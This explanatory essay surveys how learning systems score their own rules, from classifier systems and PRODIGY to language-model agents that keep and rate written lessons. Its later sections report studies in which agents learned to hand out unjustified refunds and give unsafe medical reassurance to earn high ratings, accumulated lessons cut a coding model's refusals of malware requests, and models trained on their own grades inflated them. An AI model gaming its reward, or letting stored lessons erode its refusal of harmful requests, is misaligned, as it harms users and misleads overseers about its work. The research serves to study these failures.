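| Whole lists, random choice among matching rules | 724 |
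| Single rules, profit sharing | 632 |
| Single rules, bucket brigade | 468 |
| Random moves | 250 |

The 724 is perhaps the most informative figure, because that system kept no scores for individual rules and still beat both systems that selected rules by strength. The comparison is not quite even, since the list-based systems stored far more rules, and Grefenstette cautioned that the results for single-rule systems depended on settings that nobody had much experience tuning. He reported similar results on other state spaces but did not claim to know how far the advantage extended.

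### Strong overgeneral rules

The averaging that inflated R4 can also favor a bad rule in a single step. Suppose situations A and B are equally common, and rule X recommends the same action in both. The action is right in A, where it earns 1000, and wrong in B, where it earns 0. Rule Y applies only in B and recommends the right action there, which earns 100. X averages 500 and Y averages 100, so when B comes up, the system follows X and earns 0 instead of 100.

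Researchers call X a strong overgeneral rule. It is overgeneral because it covers situations that need different actions, and strong because it scores higher than a correct competing rule. Both rules' averages are accurate, but the system errs by using X's average over A and B to decide what to do in B alone.

Adding a specialist for A reduces X's advantage over Y but doesn't remove it. Suppose the population also contains a rule Z that applies only in A and earns 1000, and the system picks among matching rules in proportion to their strength, as in Grefenstette's model. Z is then picked most of the time in A, so a larger share of X's uses fall in B, and X's average drops to 200. That is still twice Y's score, so X acts in B two times out of three, and the average reward there is about 33 instead of 100. A genetic algorithm that chose parents by strength would also make two copies of X for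 every copy of Y. If it eventually deleted Y, the system would have no rule for acting correctly in B until it happened to generate another.

The problem arises only when rewards are unequal. If Y earned 1000 for being right in B, it would outscore X, which averages 500. More generally, if X earns R when it is right, is right in a fraction q of its uses and earns nothing otherwise, its average is qR. This is always below R, so X can outscore a correct rule only if that rule earns less than R. Correct rules for rare situations are especially easy to outscore. If A comes up nine times as often as B, X averages 900 and would beat Y even if Y earned 800.

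In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (2004), Kovacs traced strong overgeneral rules to this kind of inequality, which he called bias in the reward function. In *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* (2001), he had already called such rules the "Achilles' heel" of traditional classifier systems and given some indication of which reward functions avoid them.

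Choosing a better reward function is hard in practice. A designer may have good reason to reward some correct actions more than others, for instance because a mistake in A does more harm than a mistake in B. In tasks with several steps, Kovacs notes, the bias arises without anyone choosing it. Many such systems discount future reward, so an action far from the goal counts for less than one next to it. With a discount factor of 0.7 per step and a reward of 1000 at the end, the correct action five steps before the last one is worth about 168. A rule that is right at the last step and wrong at the earlier one averages at least 500 if it acts equally often in both places, so it scores higher than a rule that takes only the correct earlier action.

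### XCS: scoring a rule by how well it predicts

Stewart Wilson's XCS, published in 1995, changed the genetic algorithm to select rules for accurate predictions instead of large rewards. Each rule predicts the reward that will follow its action and keeps a running average of its prediction error. The rule's fitness, which determines whether it reproduces, depends on that error. The system still uses predicted reward to choose its actions.

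In the version that became standard, a rule has accuracy 1 if its average error e is below a small threshold e₀. Above the threshold, its accuracy falls steeply:

κ = α(e/e₀)^−ν

Rule X predicts 500, but the reward is always 1000 or 0, so its average error is 500. With the common settings α = 0.1 and ν = 5, and an error threshold of 10, its accuracy is 0.1 × 50⁻⁵, or about three ten-billionths. Rule Y predicts 100, always gets 100, and has an accuracy of 1.

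XCS also assigns high fitness to accurate rules about bad actions. A rule predicting that X's action earns 0 in B is always right, so it is as fit as Y. In B, this rule outweighs X in the forecast for the bad action, so XCS compares roughly 0 with Y's 100 and chooses correctly. This requires a larger population, because the system stores rules for actions it should never take. *Strength or Accuracy?* points to an apparent benefit of accuracy-based fitness for deciding when to explore and when to exploit. A plausible reason is that a system that deletes every low-reward rule also loses its record of which actions failed.

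Kovacs compared XCS with SB–XCS, a counterpart that bases fitness on strength, and showed that strong overgeneral rules are fit in SB–XCS but not in XCS. He had to simplify the systems drastically, so his analysis explains the failure but doesn't predict how often it will happen in a full-sized system.

He also showed how to build overgeneral rules that XCS overrates, which can happen when rewards are noisier in some situations than in others. Suppose an action in situation C earns a reward of 0 or 1000 with equal chance, while the same action in situation D always earns 700. A specialist for C correctly predicts an average of 500, but it is off by 500 on every try. A rule covering both situations predicts 600. Its average error is 500 in C and 100 in D, or 300 overall. By the formula above, the general rule is about 13 times as accurate as the specialist, because its small errors in D lower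 its average error.

Now suppose a different action in C always yields 550. The general rule dominates the forecast for the first action and raises it to about 593, so XCS takes that action and receives 50 points less on average than the better action would yield. Every number in the record is again right, but the error measure combines how unpredictable the world is with how badly the rule lumps situations together.

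Pier Luca Lanzi describes a different problem. XCS bases each rule's fitness on its accuracy relative to the other rules that apply in the same situation. A rule with no competitors therefore gets high fitness however inaccurate it is, and it may reproduce and reduce performance. This matters most in parts of the task that the system has hardly explored, where a poor rule is more likely to be the only one that applies.

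In *XCS with Eligibility Traces*, Drugowitsch and Barry (2005) wrote that XCS was robust when reward followed immediately but still struggled to find optimal solutions efficiently when many actions came before the reward. Accuracy-based fitness removes one way for a bad rule to be favored, but rules early in a long chain of actions still need a good estimate of what their actions lead to.

### PRODIGY: correct rules that slow the program down

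PRODIGY's rules came with a much stronger guarantee. The program used search to solve planning problems, such as how to stack blocks in a given order, and it learned control rules for which options to try or reject. *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, by Minton and Carbonell, describes how it learned from failures and interfering goals as well as from solutions.

PRODIGY learned by a method called explanation-based learning. It took a single decision from its own search and used a theory of the domain and of its own workings to explain why the decision had succeeded or failed. It then kept the general conditions of that explanation as a rule, which was correct if the theory was. For example, if PRODIGY put block A on block B before putting B on C, it would have to take A off again to move B. That explanation doesn't depend on these particular blocks, so the program could learn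 to build any such tower from the bottom up.

A correct rule can still waste time because the program must check the rule's conditions before using it. Conditions with several variables can take a very long time to check. If a condition mentions four blocks and there are 20 on the table, the program may have to consider up to 160,000 combinations. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Explanation-Based Learning*, noted that learned expressions could be slow to evaluate and had PRODIGY rewrite them in simpler forms, a step they called compression. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, stated that the total time saved by using a rule must exceed the total time spent testing whether it applies.

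The danger that learned knowledge costs more than it saves became known as the utility problem. Steven Minton, who made it the subject of his 1988 thesis, measured a rule's value as

utility = average savings × application frequency − average match cost

Application frequency is the fraction of tests in which the rule applies. Match cost is the time spent on each test, whether or not the rule applies.

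Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies, applies in 5% of the decisions where PRODIGY tests it, and takes 12 milliseconds to test. Its utility is 200 × 0.05 − 12 = −2 milliseconds per decision, so the rule slows PRODIGY down on average.

A success record would show 50 successes in 50 uses. The loss comes mainly from the 950 occasions when the program tested the rule without using it, which a count of successes per use leaves out. (Written lessons have a similar drawback, since they take up space in a language model's prompt whether or not they help.) Modest changes can eliminate the loss. This rule would break even if it applied in 6% of decisions, and if compression cut its match time from 12 to 8 milliseconds, it would gain 2 milliseconds per decision instead of losing 2.

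### Estimating what a rule saves

Two of the three terms were easy to measure. While PRODIGY solved practice problems, it could time each test of a rule and count how often the rule applied. Savings were harder to measure, because once a rule prunes a branch of the search, the program can't time how long the branch would have taken. PRODIGY therefore estimated savings from the example that had produced the rule, where it had searched the branch and could measure the time taken. If later use showed that testing a rule took more time than the rule was estimated to save, the program discarded it.

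A single example is a weak basis for estimating a rule's average savings. Suppose a rule applies in 7% of decisions, takes 12 milliseconds to test and saved 200 milliseconds in the original example. Its estimated utility is +2 milliseconds per decision. If it typically saves only 150 milliseconds, its true utility is −1.5. Further use would improve the estimates of how often the rule applies and how long it takes to test, but the savings estimate would stay at 200 milliseconds.

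Minton tested the learned rules in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling work in a machine shop. In each, PRODIGY solved the test problems faster overall with its learned and filtered rules than with no control rules. This was good evidence that filtering by utility could work. But Oren Etzioni, who had also worked on PRODIGY, later found that a modest change to the blocks domain could turn the benefit of learning into a loss, so the filter's success depended partly on the domain.

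### Why rules cannot be priced one at a time

The formula gives each rule its own utility, but a rule's savings depend on which other rules are present. Suppose two rules prune the same 200-millisecond branch, apply in the same 10% of decisions, and each take 12 milliseconds to test. Either rule alone saves a net 20 − 12 = 8 milliseconds per decision. Together they still save only 20, because the program can skip the branch only once, but testing both takes 24, so the pair adds 4 milliseconds to the average decision.

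If the program credits each rule with the savings from its original example, both records show a gain of 8 milliseconds and both rules stay. A stricter program might measure what each rule adds while the other is present. That value is −12 milliseconds for both, since removing either one would save its match cost and lose nothing. But deleting both at once would lose the 8 milliseconds that one of them could have provided, so the program has to delete one rule and then measure the other again.

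A new rule can also steer the search away from states where an older rule used to apply, which lowers the older rule's frequency without changing its match cost. Or it can lead the program into states where the older rule applies more often. A rule's measurements reflect the set of rules in place when they were made, so each change to the set makes them a little less reliable.

The same difficulty affects macros, learned shortcuts that combine several steps into one. Macros are often redundant because the program also keeps the original steps. If a macro fails, the program may repeat the same search using those steps. Subramanian and Hunter, in *Measuring Utility and the Design of Provably Good EBL Algorithms*, gave an algorithm for estimating how much work it takes to solve a whole distribution of problems, with the user setting the allowed error and the required confidence. They used it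 to test for a property they called separability, which ensures that redundant macros speed up problem solving.

### COMPOSER and PALO

Jonathan Gratch and Gerald DeJong designed COMPOSER, described in 1992, to handle interactions between rules. It estimated how much utility each candidate rule would add to the rules already in use. The candidates didn't affect the search during this process, so the program still explored the branches that a candidate would have pruned and could measure the effort spent on them. A single problem could therefore provide data on many candidates, including the savings that PRODIGY had to estimate from one example.

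COMPOSER added a rule only when the data showed, at a confidence level chosen by the user, that the rule's contribution was positive. It then started new statistics for the remaining candidates, because the old ones measured their value alongside the previous set of rules. In the example of the two overlapping rules, it would add one, measure the other again and find that the second now took 12 milliseconds per decision and saved no time.

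Russell Greiner and Igor Jurisica's PALO ("probably approximately locally optimal"), also from 1992, applied a similar idea to changes in a problem solver more generally. PALO compares possible changes to the current program on sample problems and adopts one only when the results show with high confidence that it is an improvement. It stops when the results show with confidence that none of the available changes would help by more than a small amount.

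The confidence comes from bounds on how far an average can stray by luck. Suppose the difference in solving time between the old and new programs always lies between −1000 and +1000 milliseconds. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average difference over n problems overstates the true one by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt² / 2000²)

This bound requires about 600 problems to accept an observed average gain of 100 milliseconds with a 5% risk that the change is useless or harmful, and about 15,000 to accept a gain of 20 milliseconds. These bounds are cautious, and the real risk is usually smaller, but they show why small improvements are hard to certify.

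Testing many changes also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, which is the selection effect behind the hundred identical rules. With 100 candidates, one safe response is to allow each a 0.05% risk, which keeps the total within 5%. Detecting the 100-millisecond gain then takes about 1,520 problems instead of 600. When the length of the search is unknown, PALO gives each successive test a smaller share of the allowed risk. If the share for test i is proportional to 1/i², the shares have a finite sum, so the total risk can be kept within the limit however many tests are run.

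Both methods hill-climb, accepting one improvement at a time. If two rules save time only when used together, neither may look worth adding on its own, and the program may never try the pair. COMPOSER's statistics assume that averages over its samples are close to normally distributed, while PALO's bounds need a known limit on how large a difference can be. A few extremely slow problems can distort COMPOSER's averages or make PALO's limit so large that the test needs an impractical number of samples.

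In a program that keeps running, the assumption most likely to fail is that practice problems come from the same distribution as future ones. Suppose the rule that takes 12 milliseconds to test and saves 200 when it applies is applicable in 7% of decisions during practice. It saves an average of 2 milliseconds per decision, and with enough problems either method could correctly approve it. If the work then changes so that the rule applies in only 5% of decisions, it adds an average of 2 milliseconds per decision. Practising longer on the old problems would only have strengthened the evidence for the rule. To detect the change, the program would have to keep counting how often the rule applies after approving it, and give recent counts more weight than old ones.

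## Language-model agents that keep scores on their own lessons and skills

PRODIGY's rules were pieces of code, so the program could time each one. Many language-model agents keep rules that are harder to measure, such as the written lesson "check that a file exists before editing it". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how such agents can improve without retraining the language model, by changing the scaffold around it, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control code. These changes are usually faster than retraining and easier to undo.

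After each task, a language model reads the transcript and writes a lesson or saves a skill, which is a reusable procedure or piece of code. When a new task arrives, the harness searches the stored lessons for ones that seem relevant and puts them in the prompt. Some harnesses also keep a score for each lesson.

### Three ways to score a lesson

ExpeL, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, scored its lessons by vote. The agent worked through a set of training tasks and retried the ones it failed. A language model then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, looked for patterns across successes at different tasks, and edited a shared list of lessons. It could add a lesson, reword one, or vote for or against one. Each lesson started with a count of 2, gained 1 for each upvote or rewording, and lost 1 for each downvote. ExpeL deleted a lesson when its count reached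 0.

The training environment checked whether an attempt had succeeded, for example by comparing an answer with the correct one. But a language model cast the votes on lessons after reading the transcripts, so the votes did not measure how the agent performed with a lesson in its prompt. A vague lesson such as "plan before acting" fits almost any successful transcript, so it could collect upvotes without helping much.

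Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), published in 2025 by researchers at Stanford, SambaNova and Berkeley, keeps two counters for each lesson, one for "helpful" marks and one for "harmful" marks. After the agent has used its list of lessons on a task, a language model reviews the attempt and marks individual lessons. Keeping the counts separate distinguishes a lesson with 12 helpful and 9 harmful marks from one with 3 and 0, although both have a net score of 3.

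ACE uses the results of running the agent's code, or correct answers where they exist, to determine whether a task succeeded. The language model then assigns credit to particular lessons. The ACE paper reports average gains of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks, but it also reports that the method can worsen performance when the agent has neither correct answers nor reliable execution results.

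Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, replace the language model's opinion of a lesson with a number learned from rewards. Each memory contains a description of the task it came from, a record or summary of what the agent did, and a utility Q. For a new task, the harness discards memories from tasks that are not similar enough and keeps a few of the closest. It then ranks those by

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

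after converting similarity and Q to a common scale. Suppose three memories have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and utilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Similarity alone would favor the first and utility alone the third. With λ = 0.5, the second comes out on top because it does fairly well on both.

After the task, the environment returns a reward r, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. MemRL then updates every memory that was in the prompt:

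Q′ = Q + α(r − Q)

If α is 0.1, a utility of 0.50 rises to 0.55 after a success and falls to 0.45 after a failure. This is the same calculation as profit sharing in Grefenstette's classifier systems, and it has the same weakness, since every memory in the prompt gets the same reward whether or not it contributed.

| System | Score | What decides that the task succeeded | What decides that the lesson helped |
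|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | 2 + upvotes + rewordings − downvotes | The training environment | A language model reading transcripts |
| ACE | Separate counts of helpful and harmful marks | Execution results or correct answers | A language model reading transcripts |
| MemRL | Running average of rewards | The environment | Nothing: all memories in the prompt share the result |

### A useless lesson that outranks a useful one

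Suppose an agent faces easy tasks, which it solves 90% of the time without help, and hard tasks, which it solves 30% of the time. Lesson A has no effect. Lesson B raises the chance of success by ten percentage points on every task. The harness retrieves A mostly for easy tasks and B mostly for hard ones.

| | Lesson A | Lesson B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 80 uses, 90% success | 20 uses, 100% success |
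| Hard tasks | 20 uses, 30% success | 80 uses, 40% success |
| Recorded success | 78% | 52% |
| Success on the same tasks without the lesson | 78% | 42% |
| Real effect | 0 points | +10 points |

The useless lesson scores 26 points higher than the useful one, B, even though B did better on both easy and hard tasks. The overall average mostly reflects which tasks each lesson was used on. Strong overgeneral rules in classifier systems also benefited from averaging over different situations, though they did active harm in some of them.

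More data would not fix the ranking. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the mix of tasks and the language model stay the same, a memory's expected utility settles at

Σₛ E[r | s, m] × Pr(s | m)

where s is a task and m is the memory. In words, this is the average reward with the memory in the prompt, weighted by how often the harness retrieves it for each kind of task. They present the result as a guarantee of stability. For lessons A and B, the formula gives 0.78 and 0.52, so the scores would settle on the wrong order.

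ACE could avoid the mistake if its language model detected that A had done nothing. But if the model tended to mark lessons helpful after successes and harmful after failures, A would get about 78 helpful and 22 harmful marks, and B would get about 52 and 48.

The wrong ranking matters most when both lessons match a task and the harness has room for only one. If the harness always picks the lesson with the higher score, and future tasks are half easy and half hard, the agent will use A every time and succeed on 60% of tasks instead of the 70% it would reach with B. A's average will gradually fall towards 60%, but B's score will stay at 52% because the agent no longer uses it.

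MemRL might escape this trap by luck, because its running average gives recent results more weight and so keeps fluctuating. With α = 0.1 and independent tasks, A's score would vary around 60% with a standard deviation of about 11 points. It would probably dip below 52% eventually, and the harness would try B. B's score would then start rising towards 70%, and B would usually stay ahead. A plain average over hundreds of uses moves much less, so the harness might never try B again. A harness that deletes low-scoring lessons might already have removed B.

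### Leaving lessons out at random

One way to expose lesson A is to leave it out of the prompt at random. Each time the harness retrieves a lesson, it flips a coin to decide whether to include it. The harness then compares the agent's success rates with and without the lesson.

The coin doesn't depend on difficulty, so both groups should have about the same mix of easy and hard tasks. For A, the expected success rate is 78% with or without the lesson. For B, it is 52% with the lesson and 42% without it. The harness should rank lessons by the difference between these two rates, not by the raw success rate. None of the three scoring rules above makes this comparison.

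Sorting tasks by difficulty would also work here, because B leads in both groups. But unlike random omission, it would require data on how hard each task was and on anything else that affected both retrieval and success.

The main drawback is that this takes many tasks. If the agent uses B on 50 tasks and omits it on 50, the measured difference has a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the effect. With about 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 5 points. Omitting B only a tenth of the time would sacrifice less performance but would require about 1,100 tasks for the same precision. Several lessons can share the same tasks if the harness randomizes each one independently. On a benchmark, an agent can also attempt the same task with and without a lesson, which it usually can't do with a real customer.

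Overlapping lessons cause the same trouble as PRODIGY's overlapping control rules, because leaving one out may change nothing even though its advice is valuable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MemRL has no way to determine which of several memories led to a reward, and suggest Shapley values as a possible remedy. A Shapley value averages what a lesson adds across all combinations of the other lessons. Ten lessons have 1,024 possible combinations, counting the empty one, so an agent with many lessons would have to estimate the values from a sample.

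### Evidence that learned scores help

MemRL's flawed scores still seem useful. Zhang and colleagues tested MemRL on programming, operating-system and database tasks, a simulated household called ALFWorld, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The agents went through each set of tasks ten times. On the last pass, MemRL's average success rate was 77.2%, compared with 63.1% for agents without memory and 73.6% for MemP, an earlier memory system that does not learn utilities.

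Some of that gain may have come from repeating the same tasks. A better test froze the memory and gave the agents new tasks, this time without Humanity's Last Exam. MemRL averaged 79.4%, MemP 76.6% and agents without memory 70.9%. MemRL raised success from 83.6% to 97.9% in ALFWorld, but only from 48.5% to 50.8% in programming.

Zhang and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on utility, and found that weighting similarity and utility equally worked best. When the agent used similarity alone, it chose memories that looked relevant but didn't help, and when it used utility alone, its performance was unstable. This is fairly direct evidence that the scores carried useful information, because the agents differed only in how they chose among their memories.

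Tasks that used the memories with the lowest utilities succeeded 21.5% of the time, and those that used the memories with the highest succeeded 88.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the utilities rank memories well by likelihood of success. The utilities do, but the result is weaker evidence than it seems that highly ranked memories help. Lesson A's score would also predict success, because the harness used A on easy tasks.

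Learning from other tasks did not help everywhere. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents that could learn only from their own earlier attempts at the same question eventually solved 61.0% of the questions, while the full system solved 60.6%. The questions had little in common, so a lesson from one rarely applied to another.

### Agents that learn to please the customer

In the two-lesson example, the reward was correct and only the credit was wrong. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents whose reward was a poor guide to the goal. They told their customer-service agent that an interaction was successful if the customer's satisfaction score was 90 or higher. The agent's memory listed how often each available action had led to such a score, along with three past successes and three failures.

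Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases of this kind in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models of the time. An AI judge and a human judge checked whether the agent had acted against the interests of the user or of the organization it worked for. The models did so in an average of 71.8% of cases when the prompt included the memories, and in none when it didn't. In one medical case, an agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

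These memories were written by hand to make a bad action look successful, so the experiment shows how easily a misleading record can sway an agent, but not how often such a record would arise in normal use.

In a second experiment, the memory started empty and grew over 100 rounds. One language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, played both the customers and the service agent, and an evaluator agent playing the customer rated each reply. Every ten rounds, Shao and colleagues tested the service agent on ten queries. It behaved much the same until round 60, when its rate of unsafe responses jumped. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then started to associate refunds with high ratings and offered them too readily.

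Ten queries per test is a small sample, and simulated customers may be easier to please than real ones. But nobody planted the bad lesson in this experiment, and one well-rated refund seems to have been enough to start the change.

This failure came from the score, a customer rating that measured satisfaction but not whether the refund was justified. The agent was probably right that refunds led to high ratings, so better credit assignment would not have helped. If the harness had left the refund lesson out at random, the results would probably have confirmed that the lesson raised ratings, which would have strengthened the case for keeping it.

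### Lessons that made a coding agent refuse less

Shao and colleagues also found that learned lessons made a coding agent's model less likely to refuse requests for malicious code, with no satisfaction score involved. They let the agent, SE-Agent, learn for three rounds from 50 software problems. They then gave its model 160 requests for malicious code, first without the lessons and then with them. The model refused 99.4% of the requests without the lessons but only 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

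The lessons came from ordinary programming work, and the agent had not been rewarded for writing malware. The problem came from the text in the prompt. The lessons may not be the only cause, however, because the prompt that contained them also included instructions to learn from past successes and use those strategies to complete the current task, while the original prompt's only instruction was to be a helpful coding assistant. A test with the longer instructions and harmless filler in place of the lessons would have separated the two effects.

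Shao and colleagues told the agents to treat memories as references and make independent decisions. This instruction raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9% and cut the rate of bad decisions in the 40 hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%, but most of the damage remained in both experiments.

### The same tasks in a different order

Even with an accurate reward, learning from experience can make an agent worse. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory saves short procedures from successful attempts and puts all of them in the prompt. ReasoningBank writes more general lessons from both successes and failures, and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. Neither method, as tested, kept a score for each lesson, but both used the result of a task to decide what to learn from it.

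Earlier work had used a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. Ye and colleagues found such judgements unreliable, so they gave the memory-writing model the benchmark's result instead. They ran each experiment three times, mostly with GPT-5-mini, and also shuffled the tasks.

On the 812 tasks of the WebArena benchmark, the agent without memory succeeded 54.8% of the time. The averages with memory were:

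| Task order | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| First shuffle | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Second shuffle | 49.8% | 50.7% |

ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the original task order and lost an average of about 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. After three more runs in the original order, the difference was 1.4 points (p = 0.07), so the gain could plausibly have been chance.

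The original order tended to put easier tasks first. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory passed around 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% after task 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks has more successes to learn from before it reaches the difficult ones.

The same task order would distort a score based on success rates. A useless lesson added at the start of the sequence could quickly reach a success rate near 75%, while an equally useless one added later might stay below 40%. The harness would then rank the older lesson higher only because it was present during the easy tasks.

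Memory also made results less consistent. Ye and colleagues compared the two methods with the no-memory agent in 12 groups of tasks across three benchmarks, and results varied more between runs with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. A chance success early in a run can produce a lesson that affects many later attempts. The evidence for increased variation was weaker with two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

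The effect of task order is somewhat uncertain. Ye and colleagues compared all three orders with the same no-memory result, but shuffling could have lowered performance even without memory if the agent's actions on one task changed a website in a way that affected later tasks. ReasoningBank also did slightly better than the no-memory agent in both shuffled orders on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark that requires the agent to understand images. But shuffling hurt ReasoningBank on WebArena with the other two models as well, so the problem was not limited to GPT-5-mini.

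Memory did help in some cases. In the original order, ReasoningBank raised success from 45.8% to 52.8% on WebArena's shopping tasks and from 53.9% to 59.3% on its GitLab tasks, though it lowered success on map tasks. Synapse, which shows the agent examples of past attempts instead of general lessons, raised overall success from 29.7% to 33.2% on SCUBA, a benchmark of customer-management software.

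Stronger agents may have less to gain from these methods. Agent Workflow Memory originally improved a WebArena agent from 32.7% to 36.3%, and ReasoningBank improved another from 46.7% to 53.9% on a subset of the tasks. Even without memory, the agent that Ye and colleagues built succeeded more often than either of those.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong lessons

Ye and colleagues read some of the lessons that ReasoningBank had written and found two kinds of error. Sometimes the benchmark's verdict misled the agent. Other times the verdict was correct, but the language model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

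One wrong verdict came from a question about how much a customer had spent at a shop on a particular day. The agent correctly answered $0.00, but the benchmark's expected answer was "0" and a bug made "0.00" count as different. The language model then wrote a lesson to explain a failure that had not happened, about checking whether the customer had used another account.

A verdict can also be correct about the answer and still reward a poor method. In one task, the agent had to determine whether the drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University could be done within an hour. The map website did not give a route, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, added 30%, guessed a speed, and correctly answered yes. It then saved the method as a reliable fallback and used it on other map tasks, including ones where a rough estimate was not good enough.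 The earlier the agent saved this lesson, the more often it retrieved it later in the run.

The agent also misunderstood some real failures. In one task, a user with a teeth-grinding problem asked to see something that might help, and the agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in an online shop. It gave medical advice instead, and the benchmark correctly marked this as a failure. The agent then drew the lesson that it should ask for more details about the patient before giving medical guidance, which would not have helped it find the mouth guard.

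Other lessons recommended things the agent could not do. The agent could use only a web browser, but the model that wrote the lessons did not have that information and repeatedly suggested using APIs. It also suggested asking the user for confirmation, which is often sensible in real life. The benchmark had no user to reply, so the agent could wait until time ran out.

Scoring each lesson might eventually reveal that the advice about APIs is bad, especially if the harness sometimes left the lesson out and compared the results. Scoring would help much less with the haversine lesson, because it would rely on the same verdicts that had made the method look good. Whenever a rough estimate happened to give the right answer, the lesson's score would rise.

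Ye and colleagues tried to improve the lessons by showing the memory-writing model the benchmark's detailed marking criteria and telling it which of the agent's clicks and text entries had failed. They also instructed it to avoid lessons about APIs and user confirmation. Together, these changes raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. Both results were still below the 54.8% that the agent achieved with no memory, even though the marking criteria included parts of the correct answers, which an agent doing real work would not normally have.

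## Language models trained on their own grades

The agents in the last section stored what they learned as text, which a person can read and delete. A language model can also learn from scores when training changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning, a training program samples outputs from the model, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the weights so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely. Finding and undoing the effect of a bad score after training is much harder than deleting a bad lesson.

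The reward usually comes from people, an answer key or a separate grader. Some methods take it from the model itself, by having the model grade its own work or by checking whether its answers agree with each other.

### Why a self-assigned grade beats honest work

David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting analyse the simplest case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, from November 2025. At each step, their agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on a measurement, which may not match how well the agent did. They assume that one manipulating action, available in every state, always produces a measured reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1. They prove that the manipulating action is better than honest work in every state, by at least 1 − r.

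The proof takes a few lines. With a discount factor of γ per step, an agent that always manipulates the measurement collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is the most any agent can get. An agent that works honestly for one step and does the best thing afterwards gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The gap is at least 1 − r. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.2, the two totals are 10 and 9.2, so one step of honest work costs the agent 0.8.

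The assumptions leave out any penalty for getting caught. They treat manipulation as something that always works, never lowers the agent's reward and stays available. If an auditor catches a fraction p of inflated grades and sets their reward to 0, inflation earns 1 − p on average, and an agent that earns r honestly does better by staying honest once p exceeds 1 − r. The auditor has to catch more than 80% of inflated grades if honest work earns 0.2, but just over 10% is enough if it earns 0.9. A fine of 4 for each inflated grade caught would lower the first threshold from 80% to 16%.

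The lemma also describes the best strategy for a given reward, but training may never find that strategy, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model happens to try. A model will easily stumble on writing a high number, but is less likely to find a tampering strategy that takes many steps.

In the language-model version, the model writes an answer and a grade, and the grade is the reward. A perfect answer with a grade of 1 therefore gets the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1. So the lemma predicts that grades will inflate, but not that answers will get worse.

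### Paying a model for its own grade

Africa and Ting tested this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
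|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from using the grade as the reward.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't. The model overrated its summaries even when its grades didn't affect its reward, and using the grade as the reward added another 0.37 to the inflation.

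Some of the 0.55 may come from how "accuracy" was measured. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score poorly, so a grade of 0.7 for a summary with a ROUGE score of 0.2 may not be overconfident. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because both used ROUGE.

Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20, even when the grade was the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation becomes attractive earlier in training on ambiguous tasks such as summarisation, because honest work looks less rewarding. But inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks has an inflation of 0.20, so the difference between tasks may mostly reflect how much inflation was possible on each.

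Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting think capable models may treat accuracy and inflation as separate sources of reward. But a correct answer earned nothing extra in this condition, so Mistral may have just kept an ability it already had. Llama mostly stopped doing the task, possibly because each update adjusted the answer and the grade together. Any answer that came before a high grade would then become more likely, whether or not it was good. Profit sharing in classifier systems spread credit in much the same way.

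The experiment is small, and Africa and Ting don't say how many times they repeated each run. It shows that a model can learn to write high grades within 500 rounds when they are its only reward, which is hardly surprising, and that its accuracy can collapse along with this. Africa and Ting also warn, though they did not test it, that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it.

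### Self-rewarding models and self-refinement

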